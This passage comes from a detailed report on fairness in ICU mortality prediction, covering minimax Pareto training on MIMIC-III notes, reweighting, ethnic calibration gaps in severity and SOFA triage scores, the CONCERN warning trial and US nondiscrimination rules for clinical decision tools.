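In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Natalia Martinez, Martin Bertran and Guillermo Sapiro looked for a rule that never harms one group without helping another. One model *dominates* another if its average loss is no higher in any group and lower in at least one. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other available model dominates it. The *minimax Pareto fair* model is the Pareto-optimal one with the lowest loss in its worst-off group.

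Suppose a developer can choose between three models.

| Model | Loss in group A (80% of patients) | Loss in group B (20%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Ordinary training picks model 1, which has the lowest average loss. A rule that requires equal losses picks model 3, although model 2 is better than model 3 for both groups. The minimax rule picks model 2. Martinez and colleagues prove that a model with equal losses is never better for any group than the minimax model. A policymaker who wants equality can start from the minimax model and worsen the predictions for the groups with lower losses until all groups' losses are equal.

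Finding the minimax model is a matter of finding the right weights. Under some mathematical conditions, every Pareto-optimal model minimises a weighted sum of the group losses, so the search works like this:

1. Give every group the same weight, train a model and measure each group's loss on a separate set of validation patients. The highest loss becomes the target to beat.
2. Mark every group whose loss is at or above the target.
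3. Shift weight towards the marked groups and train again.
4. If the highest loss is now below the target, save the model and lower the target.
5. Go back to step 2, for up to 20 rounds in the MIMIC-III experiment.

With the settings for that experiment, the first shift keeps half of each group's old weight and divides the other half of the total among the marked groups. With eight groups, a single marked group would go from 12.5% of the weight to 56%. If that doesn't help, the next shifts redistribute a third of the weight and then a quarter. The loop converged in the team's simulations, but the team has no proof that it always does. The finished model doesn't need a patient's group as an input.

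### The test on MIMIC-III notes

Martinez and colleagues used the same selection of notes and word features as the 2018 study, but replaced the logistic regression with a neural network. Their eight groups combined age (under 55 or older), ethnicity (white or nonwhite) and outcome (survived or died). The largest group, older white survivors, contained 56.7% of the patients. Younger nonwhite patients who died made up 0.4%, perhaps 20 people in each test set.

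The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Model | All patients | Worst group | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling from the eight groups | 79.4 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax Pareto with post-processing | 72.4 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

Minimax training raised accuracy in the worst group by almost 54 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy by 13. Simple rebalancing had already achieved 48 of those 54 points, so the search for weights added fairly little. Post-processing then narrowed the gap further, but, like the coin toss in the example above, it did so without helping the worst group. It also lowered overall accuracy by another four points.

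### Why the gain says little about ethnicity

Outcome, one of the three attributes that define the groups, accounts for nearly all of the original gap. Among older nonwhite patients, the ordinary model was right for about 98% of those who survived but only 19.0% of those who died, a difference of about 79 points. Among older white patients who died, it was right for 21.2%, about two points more than for older nonwhite patients who died.

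For patients who died, accuracy equals recall, so the worst group improves if the model predicts death more often. The published figures suggest that about 11% of the patients in this cohort died. By a rough calculation from that rate, minimax training would lead the model to correctly predict about 55 more deaths per 1,000 patients and raise about 190 more false alarms.

A hospital could make much the same trade by lowering the threshold of the ordinary model. If the only groups were "died" and "survived", the two approaches would be equivalent. With enough data, the weighted training would turn a patient's ordinary risk p into

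new risk = w₁ × p ÷ (w₁ × p + w₀ × (1 − p)),

where w₁ is the training weight of the patients who died divided by their share of the cohort, and w₀ is the same for survivors. With equal training weights and a death rate of 11%, a patient with an ordinary risk of 11% gets a new risk of 50%. Flagging everyone with a new risk of at least 50% is then the same as flagging everyone with an ordinary risk of at least 11%. Dividing the patients by age and ethnicity as well makes the match inexact, but a lower threshold on the ordinary model would have been the natural comparison, and the paper's results do not include one.

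The minimax model's predictions are also poor estimates of risk. On the scale used earlier in this report, the average Brier score worsened from 0.08 to at least 0.15, whereas assigning every patient an 11% risk would score about 0.10. A doctor could use the model as an alarm, but would be badly misled by taking a prediction of 50% to mean an even chance of death.

Results from two competing methods support this interpretation. Martinez and colleagues applied them to age and ethnicity only, because a method designed to make predictions independent of the group makes no sense when the outcome is part of the group's definition. Accuracy in the worst of the eight groups was 25.1% with one method and 32.0% with the other. Minimax training may well help an ethnic group for which a model performs poorly. Testing this would require running it on ethnic groups alone and reporting recall, false alarms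 and calibration for each.

### Hiding the attribute from the model

Another approach, adversarial training, is meant to keep the model from learning about ethnicity. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict a patient's ethnic group from the main model's internal summary of the text, while the main model learns to make those predictions wrong. If this works, the summary carries no information about the group.

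Zhang and colleagues tried adversarial training while training their BERT model on the MIMIC-III notes, before using it for any of the 57 prediction tasks. When the training was meant to hide gender, the number of tasks with a significant recall gap fell from 13 to 9, while the number with a significant specificity gap stayed at 20. The AUC for death in hospital fell only slightly, from 0.867 to 0.860. But a new classifier trained on BERT's summaries could still recognise the patient's gender with an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.917 before the adversarial training.

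The results for ethnicity were no better. This table counts tasks with a significant recall gap, before correction for multiple tests.

| Group | Ordinary BERT (in the group's favour) | After adversarial training (in the group's favour) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 4 (3) | 6 (6) |
| Black | 5 (1) | 7 (5) |
| Hispanic | 7 (0) | 6 (0) |
| Asian | 8 (5) | 7 (2) |
| Other | 10 (0) | 11 (1) |

The total rose from 34 to 37. Black patients seem to have gained and Asian patients to have lost, but this may be chance, since Amir and colleagues found that the direction of the gaps for Black patients often changes with the random seed. Hispanic patients and the "Other" group were still at a disadvantage in almost every task with a significant gap.

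Zhang and colleagues suspect that their adversary was too small to be effective against BERT. They also doubt that a summary should have no trace of the group, because this leads to demographic parity, which is the wrong target when death rates differ. Ethnicity would be hard for even a stronger adversary to remove, because many ordinary clinical words in the notes help reveal it.

John Chen and colleagues applied a milder version to single words, which their network represents as vectors (lists of numbers). They used sets of words such as "black", "caucasian", "asian" and "latino" to find the directions in which racial terms differ, then subtracted those directions from every word's vector. They left out the "Other" group because no set of words describes it.

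For disorders of lipid metabolism, this narrowed the gaps between ethnic groups and raised the AUC. Removing information shouldn't make a model more accurate, so the higher AUC probably has another cause, such as rescaling the vectors or chance differences between training runs. For death in hospital, the AUC fell from 0.841 to 0.790 with notes alone and from 0.886 to 0.870 with notes and measurements combined.

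John Chen and colleagues give detailed mortality results for insurance groups, not ethnic groups. The altered word vectors slightly widened the gap in recall between insurance groups and narrowed the gap in specificity. Post-processing of the kind Hardt proposed reduced both gaps for the combined model, but at "a major cost in performance", and it widened the recall gap for the model that used only measurements. The test data included 33 self-paying patients and 74 with government insurance, so a correction fitted to groups this small could easily fail on new patients.

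### Reweighting models that use measurements

Most other attempts to reduce the gaps in predicting ICU deaths use measurements instead of notes. In *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality*, Allen, Mataraso and colleagues (2020), some of whom worked for the company Dascena, trained decision trees on age and 13 measurements from MIMIC-III. They excluded patients of unknown ethnicity and divided the rest into white and nonwhite.

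Within each age band, they weighted patients so that race and death became unrelated. For example, in a band of 1,000 patients where 200 are nonwhite and 100 die, 20 of the deaths would be among nonwhite patients if race and death were unrelated. If only 10 were, each of those 10 patients would get a weight of 20 ÷ 10 = 2. This removes any difference in death rates between racial groups from the training data, whether it comes from a flaw in the records or from real differences in illness.

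The gap in false negative rate between white and nonwhite patients was 1.6 percentage points with the weights (p = 0.20) and 2.3 points without them (p = 0.07). Allen and colleagues call the weighted model unbiased because its gap isn't significant, but the unweighted gap isn't significant either. Each gap has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the 0.7-point improvement is weak evidence that the weights had any effect. Two established scores had larger gaps, 3.8 points for SAPS II and 7.4 for MEWS, both significant. APACHE, a severity score with no reweighting, is the better comparison for fairness, and its gap was 1.9 points.

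The study also defines its outcome as death in hospital, but its death count looks too high for that. The sample contains 9,191 deaths among 28,460 patients (32%), while the death rate for all adult admissions in MIMIC-III implies only about 5,700 deaths in hospital. The count probably includes people who died after going home, so the results may not apply to the mortality models in the other studies.

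Pfohl and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on MIMIC-III and eICU. They tried separate models for each group, equal sampling and several forms of worst-case training. Worst-case training, which is similar to the minimax method, repeatedly increases the weight of whichever groups are doing worst. They tested five definitions of "worst", including one that allows for differences in death rates and one based on AUC. They repeated all of this with patients grouped by ethnicity, sex and age.

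For deaths in the ICU, ordinary training on all patients gave the best results overall, for the worst-off group and for each group separately. Some of the groups were small, so modest benefits could have gone undetected. Pfohl and colleagues predicted death from the records available at admission for 212,140 patients at Stanford, which allowed more precise estimates. Equal sampling cut the calibration error for Black patients there by about half, from 0.0065 to 0.0030. This improvement was real but small, and the AUC did not improve.

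These results fit the interpretation of the minimax experiment. Martinez and colleagues found a large gain for the worst group when they included outcome in the groups and measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. Pfohl and colleagues found no such gain using only demographic groups and measures that don't depend on a threshold. The studies also used different inputs, so there could still be a benefit specific to notes.

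Reweighting can also push predictions in the opposite direction. When Al Noman and colleagues applied it to their MIMIC-IV model, the false positive rate was close to zero in every group, and accuracy and AUC were high. Choosing a model by false positive rate alone would have favoured this one, even though it missed most of the deaths. Its median recall in the ethnic groups was only about 0.15 to 0.45, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for the untreated model and the other methods they tried.

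The reweighted model may still be good despite its low recall. The original model greatly overestimated risk, and a well-calibrated model seldom gives anyone a risk above 50%, so low recall at that threshold is normal. The reweighted model still ranked patients well, so a lower threshold might have restored most of its recall. The team's own method, which retrained the final layers on equal numbers from 30 combined groups, had a gentler effect. Among Medicare patients, for example, it cut the median false positive rate from 0.31 to 0.23, with recall still around 0.8 or higher.

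Developers can change a large language model's prompt instead of its training. Case-based prompting adds examples of earlier patients and their outcomes to the prompt. In a 2025 experiment, it raised the AUC for predicting ICU deaths from 0.806 to 0.873. However, the AUC for all patients together can rise while the gap between two groups grows. Examples drawn mostly from one group could also teach the model patterns that don't hold for the others.

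### Whether some patients should lose accuracy to help others

Martinez and colleagues argue that a medical model should be as fair as possible without unnecessary harm, and leave policymakers to decide whether to go further and equalize the errors. Ordinary training also favors larger groups, because it counts every patient equally, so a pattern that matters to 3% of patients has little influence on the model. If those patients get much worse predictions than everyone else, it seems reasonable to accept slightly less accurate predictions for the majority. The Pareto condition at least ensures that the majority loses accuracy only if predictions improve for another group.

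Zhang and colleagues think it is unclear whether a hospital may accept worse predictions for one group in order to help another, since worse predictions can mean worse care. They would leave the decision to health care providers, case by case. Pfohl and colleagues object on more practical grounds to rules that force equal performance, because these rules often help no group and can damage calibration for everyone, including the patients they are meant to protect.

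It is also hard to say which group is worst off. In the Stanford data, the groups' ranking by loss mostly followed their death rates and had little relation to their ranking by AUC or calibration error. A minimax rule based on loss would therefore tend to favour groups with high death rates, which in the 2018 cohort means the "Other" group. White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients would all risk less accurate predictions to benefit this group, most of whose members have only a missing ethnicity entry in common.

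It may not be necessary to sacrifice one group's performance for another's. Martinez and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a single model can give every group its lowest possible loss if either ethnicity adds nothing to the prediction once the notes are known, or the notes reveal ethnicity so clearly that the model doesn't need it as an input. Real notes probably come fairly close to the second condition, since they reveal a great deal about race. Any remaining gap would come from noise, which reweighting can't remove.

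Balancing missed deaths against false alarms is easier to defend than deliberately giving one ethnic group worse risk estimates. Nobody knows in advance which patients will die, so each patient could receive a needless warning or miss a necessary one. In the experiment on the Boston notes, simple rebalancing lowered accuracy for older nonwhite survivors from about 98% to 78% and raised it most for older nonwhite patients who died. A hospital can make this trade-off openly by setting a threshold on well-calibrated risks. Deliberately worsening one ethnic group's estimates would need evidence that another group benefits, and the experiments on ICU deaths have not produced any.

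## Mortality predictions in critical-care decisions

No hospital appears to use a mortality model trained on MIMIC-III notes to guide care. The best evidence on how unequal errors would affect patients therefore comes from severity scores, which hospitals have used for decades, and from newer warning tools that draw on nursing records. The harm from a wrong prediction depends on the decision it informs, since the same error can deny a patient a ventilator in one case and lead to a little extra attention in another.

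### Who each error harms

A predicted risk of death could inform at least three decisions in intensive care. Staff could watch high-risk patients more closely or keep them in the ICU longer. Doctors could use it to decide when to discuss goals of care, meaning what the patient wants treatment to achieve and when it should stop. In a shortage, a hospital could use it to choose who gets a bed or a ventilator.

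| Decision | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The patient may get worse unnoticed | Staff spend time on someone who needed less of it |
| Goals-of-care talk | The talk may come too late for the patient to take part | The family hears a forecast that is too bleak and may agree to stop useful treatment |
| Scarce bed or ventilator | Another patient, who might have benefited more, goes without | The patient loses treatment and may die as a result |

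Suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 patients in each of two groups, C and D, and 100 patients die in each.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deaths | 70 | 30 |
| False alarms | 30 | 70 |
| Zero-one loss | 10% | 10% |
| FNR | 70% | 30% |
| FPR | 3.3% | 7.8% |

If nurses watch the flagged patients more closely, group C is worse off, because 70 of its dying patients get no extra attention, compared with 30 in group D. If the hospital withholds ventilators from flagged patients, group D is worse off, because 70 people who would have survived lose their treatment, compared with 30 in group C. The zero-one loss does not show either problem. In the 2018 audit, Asian patients had the same kind of errors as group D, so that model might have worked relatively well for them as an alarm but badly as a triage rule.

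False positives can also go undetected. If doctors stop treatment because a model predicts death, the patient usually dies, and the prediction counts as correct even if the patient would have survived with treatment.

### Severity scores overestimate some groups' risk more than others'

*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested two scores that convert measurements from the first day in the ICU into a risk of death. The study applied OASIS, which uses ten variables, to about 43,800 admissions in MIMIC-III, and APACHE IVa, which uses 142, to 122,919 admissions in eICU.

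They measured calibration with the standardised mortality ratio (SMR), the number of actual deaths divided by the number the score predicted. A ratio below 1 means the score overestimated the risk.

| Group | OASIS: AUC | OASIS: SMR | APACHE IVa: AUC | APACHE IVa: SMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| White | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Black | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
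| Hispanic | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

(The paper gives the OASIS ratio for Black patients as 0.68 in one place and 0.67 in another.)

OASIS ranked patients about equally well in all four groups, but only 64 Hispanic patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted. An audit based on AUC would have missed this error. With both scores, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was significantly lower for Black patients than for White patients.

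Rescaling the score for everyone wouldn't solve this. OASIS predicted 6,113 deaths in MIMIC-III and 4,847 occurred, so a hospital could cut every predicted risk by about a fifth. The total would then be right, but deaths among Hispanic patients would still be about 19% below the prediction, and deaths among Asian patients would be about 20% above it. (The Asian group is small, so the second figure is uncertain.)

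The cause is unclear. Care has improved since both scores were developed, but that should have affected all groups. Both scores also adjust for age, so the younger age of Black and Hispanic patients can't be the whole explanation. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that some patients arrive with abnormal measurements from long-standing illness, such as poor kidney function, so a given score reflects a smaller recent change. They also suggest that the younger groups may have less chronic disease. These two explanations partly conflict, although each could be true of different patients.

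Admission decisions may also explain the differences. The groups fall in the same order by OASIS ratio as by the ICU admission thresholds that Sadhuka and colleagues estimated for the Boston hospital. If clinicians admitted Black and Hispanic patients at lower risk, relying partly on signs that the record omits, those patients would be less ill than their measurements suggest. Missing data may add to the effect. Sarkar and colleagues excluded patients of unknown ethnicity, who die unusually often in MIMIC-III. If many of them were Black or Hispanic, the true ratios for those groups are higher than the table shows.

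These gaps matter even if nobody uses the scores at the bedside, because hospitals also use these scores to compare ICUs. With OASIS, a unit that treated only Black patients would seem to have 16% fewer deaths for its case mix than one that treated only White patients, even if both gave the care typical of MIMIC-III.

### Pandemic triage rules

In 2020, US states and hospitals prepared "crisis standards of care", rules for choosing whom to treat if intensive care ran out. Many of these rules ranked patients by the SOFA score, which gives 0 to 4 points for the failure of each of six organ systems. Under such a rule, overestimating a patient's risk of death lowers their priority for treatment.

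In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) tested three of these rules on the pre-pandemic eICU records of 95,549 Black and White patients. Both groups had a median SOFA score of 4. The death rates below come from the paper's counts for the three rules, whose different cut-offs divide the scores into five bands.

| SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
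|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–7 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 or more | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Black patients died less often than White patients with the same score, except in the band from 9 to 11, where the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). After adjustment for differences between hospitals, Black patients' odds of death were 35% lower than White patients' in the top tier of the Pennsylvania rule (scores below 6) and 22% lower in its bottom tier (12 or more).

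Creatinine, the blood measurement used for SOFA's kidney points, may be part of the problem. Miller and colleagues note that it is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with equivalent kidney function. Decisions to limit treatment don't seem to explain the gap, because it persisted among patients receiving full treatment.

As a correction, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-offs by two points for Black patients, which made the adjusted odds of death about equal among the Black and White patients who qualified for treatment. Judged by the corrected cut-offs, the Pennsylvania rule would wrongly exclude Black patients in 2,601 ICU stays (15.6%) in a severe shortage, when only the top tier gets treatment. In a mild shortage, when all but the bottom tier get treatment, it would wrongly exclude them in 379 stays, more than half of the 669 in which it would exclude a Black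 patient.

A two-point correction is probably too large. It equalizes the average risk of everyone who qualifies, whereas a triage officer has to choose between patients near the cut-off. The 2,601 stays are those with a score of 6 or 7. At those scores, the death rate was 9.4% for Black patients and 11.1% for White patients. Among White patients in this range, the death rate rises by roughly three to four percentage points per SOFA point, so the 1.7-percentage-point gap corresponds to about half a SOFA point. This estimate ignores differences between hospitals, but it suggests that the number of patients wrongly excluded is well below 2,601.

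Two studies of COVID-19 patients are compatible with the same bias. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* covers 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven system. Black patients had greater odds than White patients of a SOFA score of 6 or more, but Hispanic patients did not. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also reports higher scores for Black patients. It found no significant difference in hospital deaths, but this doesn't prove that the death rates were equal.

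### A triage score in the hospital network behind MIMIC-III

Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of MIMIC-III, came close to using such a rule in April and May 2020, when its hospital network scored ICU patients in case ventilators ran out. The score combined SOFA points with points for other serious illnesses or, from late April, for a doctor's estimate of life expectancy. The network added enough beds and ventilators, so it never applied the rule.

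*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the priority scores of 498 patients at six hospitals. The lowest-priority group included 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) and 34 of the 419 other patients (8.1%), a barely significant difference (p = 0.046). The difference between Black patients and White patients alone, 8.4% of whom were in the lowest-priority group, was not significant (p = 0.07).

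Here, however, the score showed no clear sign of misestimating Black patients' risk. Its AUC was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for White patients, and calibration tests found no significant problem in either group, although with so few patients they could have missed one. Black patients in the ICU were more likely to have COVID-19 (72% against 32% of White patients), and Riviello and colleagues report that Black patients were more severely ill overall. Priority did not differ significantly by race among patients with COVID-19 or among those without it.

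The team also simulated a shortage among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators, assuming that anyone who lost a ventilator would die. If only the highest-priority patients kept theirs, 18 of 41 Black patients (44%) who had actually survived would have died, compared with 58 of 203 others (29%). A lottery for the same number of ventilators would have caused about 88 extra deaths in all, compared with 76 under the score, and did not consistently help any racial group. In a milder shortage, the lottery would have caused 23 extra deaths, compared with 8 under the score.

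Better calibration could correct the kind of error Miller and colleagues found, but it can't remove the disparity in Boston if that arose because Black patients really were sicker. A rule that favours the patients most likely to survive will disadvantage any group that arrives in worse health, however accurate the predictions are. Miller and colleagues describe an alternative in which a hospital reserves some resources for people from disadvantaged areas and ranks patients by need or prognosis only within each category.

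### Mistrust and end-of-life care

Prognosis also depends on how patients, families and staff make decisions together. In *Modeling Mistrust in End-of-Life Care* (2018), Boag, Suresh and colleagues tried to use MIMIC-III records to measure one influence on those decisions, patients' trust in their caregivers.

No survey of trust exists for these patients, so the team looked for notes that described a patient as noncompliant, meaning that the patient had not followed medical advice, and found them for 464 of 48,273 admissions. The team then trained an L1-penalised logistic regression to predict noncompliance from 620 yes-or-no entries in the nursing charts, on topics such as pain, agitation, restraints and family meetings. It used the predicted probability as the patient's mistrust score. Agitation raised the score most, and being alert lowered it most.

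The median Black patient had a higher mistrust score than the median White patient (p = 0.003). Boag and colleagues also compared how long Black and White patients spent on ventilators and on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They included only patients who died in hospital or left for a hospice or skilled nursing facility.

| Comparison | Difference in median ventilation | Difference in median vasopressor use |
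|---|---|---|
| Black patients minus White patients | 550 minutes | 200 minutes (not significant) |
| High mistrust minus low mistrust | 2,150 minutes | 650 minutes |

Boag and colleagues conclude that the mistrust score reveals disparities in care better than race does. They argue that mistrustful patients may see a proposal to limit treatment as unjustly motivated and insist on every possible treatment. They also show that the score is almost unrelated to severity of illness at admission, as its correlation with OASIS is 0.095.

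The causation could easily run the other way. Patients on ventilators often receive sedatives, wake up confused and need restraints to stop them from pulling out the tube, so a long time on a ventilator could produce the entries that raise the mistrust score. The weak correlation with OASIS doesn't rule this out, because OASIS uses only the first day. Boag and colleagues also acknowledge that "noncompliant" can describe someone who couldn't get their medicines. The racial difference in ventilation is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on the score, but it isn't adjusted for illness or age.

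A mortality model could learn such patterns as if they were facts about the illness. For example, suppose two groups each have 100 equally ill patients. With full treatment, 40% would die in hospital. After a switch to comfort care, 90% die there and the rest go home or to a hospice. In the first group, 40 patients switch, so 36 of them and 24 of the other 60 die in hospital, a total of 60 deaths. In the second group, families are warier of proposals to switch and only 20 patients do, so 18 of them and 32 of the other 80 die in hospital, a total of 50 deaths.

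If the notes mention the switch, a model can predict a 90% risk of death for patients who were switched and 40% for everyone else. These predictions will be perfectly calibrated in both groups, but they average 60% in the first group and 50% in the second, although both groups are equally ill. If the notes don't mention the switch but do contain words that distinguish the groups, such as words about religion or a "difficult" family, the model can use those words to predict the difference in risk.

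The prediction becomes dangerous when someone uses it to decide on treatment. A doctor deciding whether to continue treatment needs to know the chance of death with full treatment, which is 40% for every patient in this example. A prediction of 90% reflects a decision that somebody has already made. If the doctor takes it as a reason to recommend comfort care to similar patients, the model will cause some of the deaths it predicts.

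### Tools in hospitals that draw on nursing records

CONCERN, an early warning system from Columbia University and its partners, is the best-tested hospital tool of this kind. It uses patterns in nurses' chart entries and free-text notes, because nurses tend to check patients more often and write more about them when they are worried. The model estimates each patient's risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours, and the patient list shows this risk as a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly. Its developers trained it on the hospitals' own records, not on MIMIC-III.

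Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units at four hospitals either to show the icon or to continue as usual. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists the trial as a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, most of them probably outside the ICU. In the units with the icon, 181 patients died (0.55%), compared with 265 (0.95%) in the others. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the icon. NEJM Journal Watch estimates that the icon prevented one death for every 250 patients.

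Part of this effect may come from how the trial counted deaths. The analysis followed each patient only until the first bad event, so it did not count deaths after sepsis or an unplanned transfer to the ICU. Unplanned ICU transfers were 25% more likely in the units with the icon. The extra transfers may well have saved lives, but they would also have removed some later deaths from the count. Comparing all deaths in hospital would show how much of the effect came from the counting method.

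The trial left out patients in hospice or palliative care and those with a "do not resuscitate" order. This avoids the most obvious confusion between a patient's prognosis and a decision to limit treatment. The data used for MIMIC-III mortality models usually include such patients.

*Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) looked for differences between groups in the same trial. Whatever a patient's race, ethnicity, sex or language, clinicians opened the screen explaining the patient's score about equally often. The reduction in deaths was similar in most groups but larger for patients whose first language was not English, whose risk fell by 58%. One possible reason is that these patients find it harder to tell staff they feel worse, so a signal based on nurses' behaviour adds more information.

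These results are encouraging, but there were only 446 deaths. If one ethnic group had 45 of them, an observed reduction of 36% would have a 95% interval from a reduction of about 65% to an increase of about 15%. Effects described as "similar in most groups" could therefore still differ widely. The study also measured use and benefit, not false negatives or false positives. If nurses were slower to notice deterioration in Black patients, CONCERN could also be slower to flag it.

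NYUTron, a language model described in 2023 by researchers at New York University, is closer to the models in the MIMIC-III studies because it takes notes directly as input. It was trained on millions of notes from the university's hospitals and predicted in-hospital death from admission notes with an AUC of 0.95. However, its real-time test on new patients was for predicting readmission, and the predictions did not influence their care.

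Predictions can also help when they come from other data. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a randomized trial with 15,965 patients, a model analyzed electrocardiograms and alerted doctors to patients with a high risk of death. The trial met its main goal. Like CONCERN, it used predictions to direct attention to patients, and a false positive does relatively little harm in that use.

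### How clinicians respond to biased advice

Two randomized experiments with written cases cast doubt on the common assumption among developers that a doctor will catch a model's mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and co-authors (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia too readily in patients aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

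In the other experiment, Hammaad Adam and co-authors (2022) gave 954 people, 438 of them clinicians, accounts of men in a mental health crisis and asked them to choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without advice, their choices did not depend on whether the man was African American or Muslim. When a biased model recommended the police more often for these men, both clinicians and laypeople followed it. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending what to do, their decisions stayed unbiased.

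Neither experiment involved predictions of death, and a clinician who knows the patient may resist bad advice better than one reading a short case. Still, the second result suggests that an ICU tool that shows a risk, such as CONCERN's coloured icon, is probably safer than one that recommends an action, such as a triage rule that turns a score directly into a priority.

### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, according to the US health department (HHS, 2026). Nearly every American hospital receives such money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", and Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* lists risk prediction and prognosis among the uses it covers.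 The rule would therefore apply to a mortality model that guided care.

A federal rule requires hospitals to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools (ADA News, *New federal rules on nondiscrimination in health care*). Specifically, they must make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule sets no limit on gaps in error rates between groups and gives neither equal error rates nor equal calibration priority.

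The focus on inputs works better for a formula that includes race than for a model that can infer race from the notes. Hospitals could argue that the duty to identify tools doesn't cover such a model, unless it uses age or the notes state a protected trait. The general ban on discriminating through the use of a tool would still apply.

A federal court struck down parts of the rule on gender identity in October 2025, but the other provisions, including these, were still in force in 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

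Enforcement for race may be weaker than the 2024 rule's text suggests. In July 2026, HHS (2026) ended "disparate-impact liability" under Title VI, the older civil rights law on race and national origin. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the old regulations covered conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination. Unequal errors in a mortality model are almost always unintended. The change leaves the 2024 rule's section on decision tools in place, but HHS, which enforces both Title VI and the 2024 rule, is now less likely to act on an error gap alone.

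Hospitals may also get less information from vendors. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), vendors of certified record software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool since January 2025, including its training data, validation, performance and known risks. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that a new federal rule eliminates these "model cards". The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect in late December 2026, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027. The government says it will reduce the burden on developers. Hospitals will still have to look for discrimination, but they may have to use their contracts to get the necessary facts from vendors.

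### Monitoring a tool after its launch

A hospital could model its monitoring on the equity study of CONCERN, which checked whether clinicians used the tool equally for all groups and whether all groups benefited. A test on old records could not measure either. The hospital could also track each group's calibration and error rates.

A hospital like the one in Boston would need about 25 years to record the roughly 190 Hispanic deaths needed to detect a ten-point gap in FNR, assuming the same rate as in the 2018 cohort, which had fewer than eight such deaths a year. Twenty similar hospitals that pooled their results could do it in about 15 months, but an average across them might hide a problem at one hospital.

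Comparing the number of deaths with the number predicted uses every patient and so gives an earlier warning. But the cohort has only 86 Hispanic deaths, so the ratio of actual to predicted deaths has a margin of error of about 21% for Hispanic patients. The 19% excess that would remain for them after rescaling OASIS would be hard to distinguish from chance, even with 11 years of data from one hospital.

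A working tool also changes the outcomes that auditors use to judge it. If an alarm brings a nurse in time and the patient survives, the alarm looks like a false positive. A group whose alarms get a quick response may seem to have a higher false positive rate than a group whose alarms staff ignore. Hospitals can measure the model's errors before it affects care by running it for some months without showing anyone its predictions. They could then introduce it in randomly chosen units first, as the CONCERN trial did, and compare each group's deaths with and without it.
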